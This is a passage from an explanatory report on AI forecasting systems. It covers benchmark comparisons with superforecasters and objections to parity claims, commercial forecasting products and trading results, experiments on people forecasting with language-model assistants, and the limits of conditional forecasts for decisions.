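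A test comparing the accuracy of Cassi's system with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. As with the Metaculus results, the test found no clear difference in accuracy, but this doesn't show that there is none.

AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them in early results by July. This was less surprising than success on market questions, since computers are good at looking up large amounts of data and working out how often something has happened before. The Forecasting Research Institute attached more importance to the market questions, where Cassi's system became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median.

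### Objections to the parity claim

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the dispute, rejects the distinction between the two kinds of question. It cites two of the institute's examples of market questions: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It argues that anyone can settle these with a sports database or climate records, and that its clients ask about new situations with little data.

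Questions about next month's goals still require a forecast, because no database contains the answers yet. But past figures are a very good starting point, and a system that does well with them may do much worse on an unprecedented diplomatic crisis. The objection therefore limits how widely the result applies, but doesn't show that the result is wrong.

A more serious problem is that systems can copy the market price, which ForecastBench lets them see. The institute had found that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, followed that price almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. By one critic's count, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the price they were shown, and none had demonstrably beaten it. A high rank on market questions could therefore reflect the market's judgment more than the system's own.

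The number of entries also affects the rankings, because when developers can enter many versions of a system, some will rank highly by luck. The gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters is small enough that this luck could affect which ranks higher.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, that rankings may change as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would remove the need to compare answers from different years.

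The Metaculus tournaments avoid that problem because Pros and bots answer the same questions at the same time. They are the better evidence that the best bots now forecast nearly as well as the best people, although each result is based on far fewer questions. ForecastBench supports the same conclusion by a different method.

### Whether there is a ceiling

Near-parity could be a brief stage before AI moves far ahead, or it could be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in a passage Alexander quotes, that much forecasting error comes from chance and that people are already close to the best possible performance. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple software tools.

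The expected Brier score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), where the first term is the forecaster's own error. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect saying that this term is already small for the best human forecasters, so a perfect machine could improve on them only slightly.

However, p depends on what a forecaster can find out. An engineer who had inspected Starship's frozen valve would have been less uncertain about the launch date than someone who had only read the news. Similarly, a machine could face less uncertainty than any human team because it reads far more, even if it reasons no better. The dispute is largely about how much useful public information the best human teams leave unused.

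In backtests, combining the forecasts of Bridgewater's system with market prices was slightly more accurate than using market prices alone. This suggests that AI can add something to human forecasts, but the result may not apply to a trained team working on one question.

Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI in general but has found no decisive argument against this prediction. In July 2026, he expected AI to be well ahead of the best human forecasters within a year if the trend continued. By November, he wrote that AI forecasters already equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. The Metaculus results are consistent with AI equaling top humans but don't show it beating them.

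Future tournaments can test the prediction. If bots keep gaining 0.9 points a month and the Pros stay the same, the bot team should be about 11 points ahead after a year, well outside the margin of error in either 2026 season. If there is a ceiling, the score should stay near zero even as models improve. The change of about one point between spring and summer 2026 is consistent with both possibilities.

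The Pros may improve too, however, because they can also use language models. In an experiment with 991 people that Metaculus cites, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the future of forecasting is superforecasters working with AI. If Pros do this, the score could stay near zero because both sides are improving, so a tie alone would not show that forecasting had reached its limit.

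## Systems in use and their value for decisions

FutureSearch sells forecasts to the public and enters bots in the Metaculus tournaments. Dan Schwarz and Lawrence Phillips founded the company in 2023 after working at Metaculus. Schwarz, whom FutureSearch lists as a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, had also built Google's internal prediction market.

A FutureSearch customer types a question, and the company's agents research it on the web. An agent here is a language model that chooses its own searches and decides what to do next. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that a typical run involves dozens of searches and page reads and costs about $1. The company's best system combines the forecasts of several runs.

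In an interview, The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Schwarz says that more than 80% of the work is finding out what is happening now. FutureSearch's first forecasters, in 2023, often had basic facts wrong about subjects like the war in Ukraine, and no later step could correct that. Agents have since become much better at research, but they can still misjudge people's motives. For example, when forecasting whether a bill will pass, an agent may miss that the president needs it to save face before a conference, which a human expert may notice. The company keeps secret how it turns research into a probability, so outsiders can judge the method only by its results.

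### A forecast in five minutes

Alexander tried the product on a new philanthropic project to end colds and other respiratory infections. He asked how likely the US rate of such infections was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources.

The forecast also came with reasons for doubt. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine research have failed against them. The project's own estimate was that it would need at least five to seven years to bring a product to market, which left little time for trials, approval and mass use. Many people wouldn't keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. And the US doesn't routinely count colds, so a real halving might be impossible to verify. This last reason lowers the chance that the question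 resolves Yes without affecting how many people catch colds, so a philanthropist would want to know how much of the doubt came from it.

Preseen's system gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording.

All three could draw on the same published evidence and start from the same history of failed vaccines, so they may share the same mistakes, and their agreement doesn't show that any of them is right. The outcome in 2040 will hardly separate them either. If the rate doesn't halve, the 7% forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.005 and the 8.8% forecast will earn 0.008. But the machine took five minutes to produce roughly the answer a skilled person would have given, so anyone who would have trusted the superforecaster's answer to this question has little reason to pay for it.

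### What trading profits show

Preseen was still testing its product with a closed group of users when Alexander wrote in July 2026. The product's strength is the amount of research it can do. De Neufville, who works with the company, describes its agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and following Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Mantic, another startup, had a bot in the top ten of both the spring Metaculus Cup and the interim standings of the summer cup.

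Preseen's founder told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market.

A very small advantage in accuracy can produce a gain of this size if a trader uses it often enough. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays a dollar, and the true chance of a payout is 55%. A bot that knows this and stakes a tenth of its money on each such bet will typically grow its money by about 0.5% per bet. At that rate, its money multiplies 57,000 times after about 2,200 bets, or ten a day for seven months. Yet its expected Brier score is only 0.0025 better than the market price's (0.2475 against 0.25), and few benchmarks could detect that difference. On 1,810 questions, FutureSearch measured its lead over another agent as 0.010, give or take 0.003, so the margin of error alone was larger than the bot's advantage.

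Preseen's bot can't have traded exactly like this, because the last stakes would have been around $200,000 each, too much for most markets to absorb. But the example shows why profits are a poor measure of accuracy. A bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a skilled person may need hours to find one mispriced contract and can put only a few thousand dollars into it before the price corrects. Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the bot had already made most of the easy profits and similar bots had begun to compete for the rest.

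Some AI systems make money on prediction markets without forecasting. Schwarz says that most of those that profit on Polymarket do so by offering to both buy and sell, by exploiting price differences, or by reacting to news before others do. The public also hears mainly about the trading bots that make money, because few founders publicize their losses.

FutureSearch's own investment record is closer to a test of forecasting. On 5 August 2025, the company forecast the long-term finances of every company in the S&P 500, spending at least $10,000. It then built a simulated portfolio that bet on the shares it judged most undervalued and against those it judged most overvalued. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reports that, as of May 2026, the portfolio's annualised alpha, or return beyond what market movements would explain, was 21%. Its Sharpe ratio, which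 compares return with volatility, was 3.1.

By a rough calculation, luck would produce a Sharpe ratio that high over nine months less than 1% of the time. But this applies only to a single portfolio chosen in advance, and nobody outside the industry knows how many similar portfolios did badly and went unpublished. Nine months is also only one period in the market. FutureSearch no longer actively updates the tool, and Schwarz concedes that the result mostly shows how good one method was when the company made the forecasts.

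### People forecasting with an assistant

Profits don't show whether a forecast helps its reader. In the experiment that Metaculus cites, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024) came closer to measuring this by testing whether people forecast better when they can talk to a language model.

In November 2023 researchers recruited 1,152 people online and analysed forecasts from the 991 who passed an attention check and used the assistant. Each person predicted six numbers for December, including the dollar's value in roubles and the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea. One group used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group used an older, weaker model told not to forecast. None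 of the models could search the internet.

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, superforecaster instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, biased instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The researchers scaled the errors to make them comparable across questions. The superforecaster assistant cut the average error by 24% and the biased assistant cut it by 28%, but the difference between the two could easily be chance.

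Deliberately bad advice helped as much as good advice, even though the biased assistant's own predictions were worse on all six questions. Much of this result comes from one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. The right answer was an enormous number, and some people may have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The biased assistant led people to much higher guesses, which happened to be closer. Without this question, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The researchers decided on this comparison only after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

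The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much better people forecast with an assistant than alone. It shows that a strong model that gives numbers helps more than a weak one that doesn't. Part of the benefit may have come from preventing very large errors, since people could type in any number and even a crude estimate would have kept them from being off by a factor of a thousand.

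Schoenegger and colleagues also tested whether a crowd's forecast gets worse when everyone uses the same assistant. The results were mixed. With the Bitcoin question excluded, the median forecast of people using the biased assistant had an error of 0.28, against 0.15 for the control group, even though individually they did better than the control group. Crowd forecasts work because individual errors partly cancel out, but a shared assistant can push everyone's errors in the same direction.

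### Gooen and the larger system

The researchers in that experiment chose the questions. Outside an experiment, someone has to work out what to ask, which is hard. Schwarz showed FutureSearch's early forecaster to dozens of people, many of them managers who made decisions all day, and was shocked at how few could think of anything to forecast. Those who thought of a question often got stuck on how to measure the outcome.

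Ozzie Gooen, who founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) in 2019 to build tools for researchers working on important problems, thinks software should do much of this work. In June 2024, Gooen argued that a forecaster should be one part of a larger system that also gathers data, interviews experts, chooses questions, builds numerical models and presents the results. For the project on colds, such a system might establish what the funder hopes to achieve, then estimate separately whether a spray will work, whether regulators will approve it and whether people will use it. If one estimate looked especially doubtful, the system could email a virologist about it.

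QURI built Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with ranges of possible values instead of single numbers. Gooen announced two more QURI tools in 2025: Squiggle AI in January, which uses a language model to write the calculations, and RoastMyPost in December, which uses language models to evaluate blog posts.

Gooen expected most automated forecasts to end up inside other software, for example in estimates of project budgets or decisions on unusual insurance claims. Tournaments and strict resolution criteria exist largely because people need incentives, whereas an AI will answer without incentives. An AI judge could settle questions that are too subjective for today's platforms. For example, the answer to "Will people consider this project a failure?" could be the average verdict from 20 runs of a fixed system. Forecasters would then be predicting the judge's verdict, including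 the effects of its biases.

One reader doubted that such a system could handle complex decisions. It would have to turn the options into questions, judge them accurately and get people to use the answers while they were still deciding. The reader imagined a treaty that a foreign government had refused to sign for twenty years, with a forecast of 10% for the coming year. A new ambassador then visits every member of parliament, which nobody has tried before, and wins the agreement. The forecast may have been reasonable, but success depended on thinking of a new option. Gooen replied that language models can propose ideas too, and that much strategic work is more routine than this. The reader suggested a test in which forecasters compare options devised by people with options devised by AI.

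Gooen had also warned that projects in this area would most likely fail by having no impact, and that improvements in the models themselves might make separate tools unnecessary. QURI's history is partly consistent with this warning. In June 2026, Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (Gooen, 2026) that the institute would stop new research and development, and left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Squiggle's online platform and RoastMyPost will keep running. Gooen cited limited money for computing and a belief that powerful AI might arrive soon, and told a reader that raising funds had been difficult. Gooen also doubted that Squiggle offered enough to build a large company on, especially as language models grew more powerful. QURI did not get far enough to test the idea of a larger system, which FutureSearch and others are still building.

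### From a forecast to a decision

Choosing between options requires a conditional forecast for each one. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts, but there is much less evidence that these forecasts are accurate. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. In November 2026, experts he spoke to expected steady improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The near-parity in tournaments therefore doesn't extend to conditional forecasts, which are the kind decisions most need.

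An accurate conditional forecast can also mislead, because it doesn't say what causes what. Alexander's example is whether a Democratic victory in an American election would harm the economy. Suppose, with invented figures, that the election has no effect on the economy at all:

| Economy before the election | Chance of this | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a later recession, whoever wins |
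|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Healthy | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Voters punish the Republican president for a weak economy, so a Democratic victory is a sign that the economy was already weak. Given that victory, the chance that it was weak rises from a half to two-thirds, and the chance of a recession is ⅔ × 60% + ⅓ × 10%, or 43%. The same calculation for a Republican victory gives 22.5%. Both forecasts are correct, but a voter who took them as advice would wrongly conclude that electing the Democrats makes a recession more likely. The causal forecast keeps the chance of a weak economy at a half, so it gives a 35% chance of a recession whoever wins.

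Alexander's contacts suggested that an AI could derive causal forecasts from conditional ones by forecasting the outcome for every combination of relevant circumstances, then comparing cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out a circumstance that affects both the decision and the outcome.

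FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use one tool for events they don't control and another for their own choices. The company says it has no general solution for causal forecasts, but thinks its method works for uses such as grantmaking when a specific person is deciding and supplies the context, and the decision is soon and hard to undo. These conditions make it less likely that the choice will reveal something new about the world. If a funder has explained its reasons and will decide tomorrow, learning that it said yes adds little information. FutureSearch worries most that a customer will mistake a conditional forecast for a causal one and never find out.

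Such mistakes are hard to discover because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice. *Forecasting the way I think about it* objects that estimating a policy's effect with all else equal is hardly forecasting, because a world in which only the policy changes never comes about, so nobody can score the estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to avoid this problem by using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can replay a saved game many times to see how often each outcome occurs, then change one decision and replay it again. This gives them the decision's true causal effect to compare with the AI's forecast. A game is much simpler than a real economy, so a good score wouldn't prove that an AI can judge economic policy. But if an AI can't tell conditional from causal questions even in *Freeciv*, governments should not rely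 on it to do so.

### Forecasts of AI progress

People who work on AI safety may be the most willing to act on forecasts, and Alexander hopes automated forecasts could soon guide their policy work and grants. But he says the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. As an example, he cites the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of that year.

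One such miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated misses in the same direction are much harder to attribute to chance, although some experts doubt that forecasting AI poses any special problem. One possible reason for the misses is that forecasters rely on how often similar things have happened before, which works badly when change is accelerating. Schwarz describes a leading human forecaster who expects to lose to FutureSearch on ordinary near-term questions but to have a huge advantage in a world that AI has transformed.

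The problem can also affect forecasts about other subjects. FutureSearch gave a 7% chance that colds would be halved by 2040, explaining that this was an extremely high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". If AI does greatly speed up medical research before then, the forecast may be far too low.

### Trust and side effects

Alexander also asked about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. The low forecasts were unwelcome because his movement had just put much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably too unusual for these systems, and admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they conflicted with his worldview.

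His reason is respectable, given the record on AI, and he adds that AI experts have sometimes outdone superforecasters on this subject. But almost anyone can find a reason to treat an unwelcome forecast as a special case. Whether the campaign is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the chance of a treaty and how much good the treaty would do, so a supporter could accept the 1% forecast and still give money. Judging this properly would take a forecast of the campaign's causal effect.

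Alexander thinks people may accept a precise probability more readily from a machine than from a person, and that a well-known brand of forecaster could earn public trust over many years. He doubts this will improve politics soon, because people with capable AI on their phones still repeat claims that it would immediately correct.

The opposite danger is that people trust the forecasts too much. The developers of FiveThirtyNine warned of this in 2024, and the errors shared by people who used the biased assistant show one way it could do harm. Over-reliance could do harm even if the forecasts were excellent. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that much of the value of forecasting comes from doing it. Someone who buys a forecast for $8 misses the benefits of taking part. A planning exercise makes experts and decision-makers think through several possible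 futures together, and Tetlock and two colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Harford cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that the only sure way to know where a person will be tomorrow is to force them to be there, and he is uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems behind these forecasts. But forecasts can also affect outcomes without coercion. If donors read that a treaty has a 1% chance and stop funding the campaign for it, the treaty becomes less likely, and the forecast will score very well if the treaty fails. Conversely, if a health ministry acts on a 70% forecast of an epidemic and prevents it, the forecast scores 0.49, worse than a fifty-fifty guess, even though it may have saved thousands of lives.
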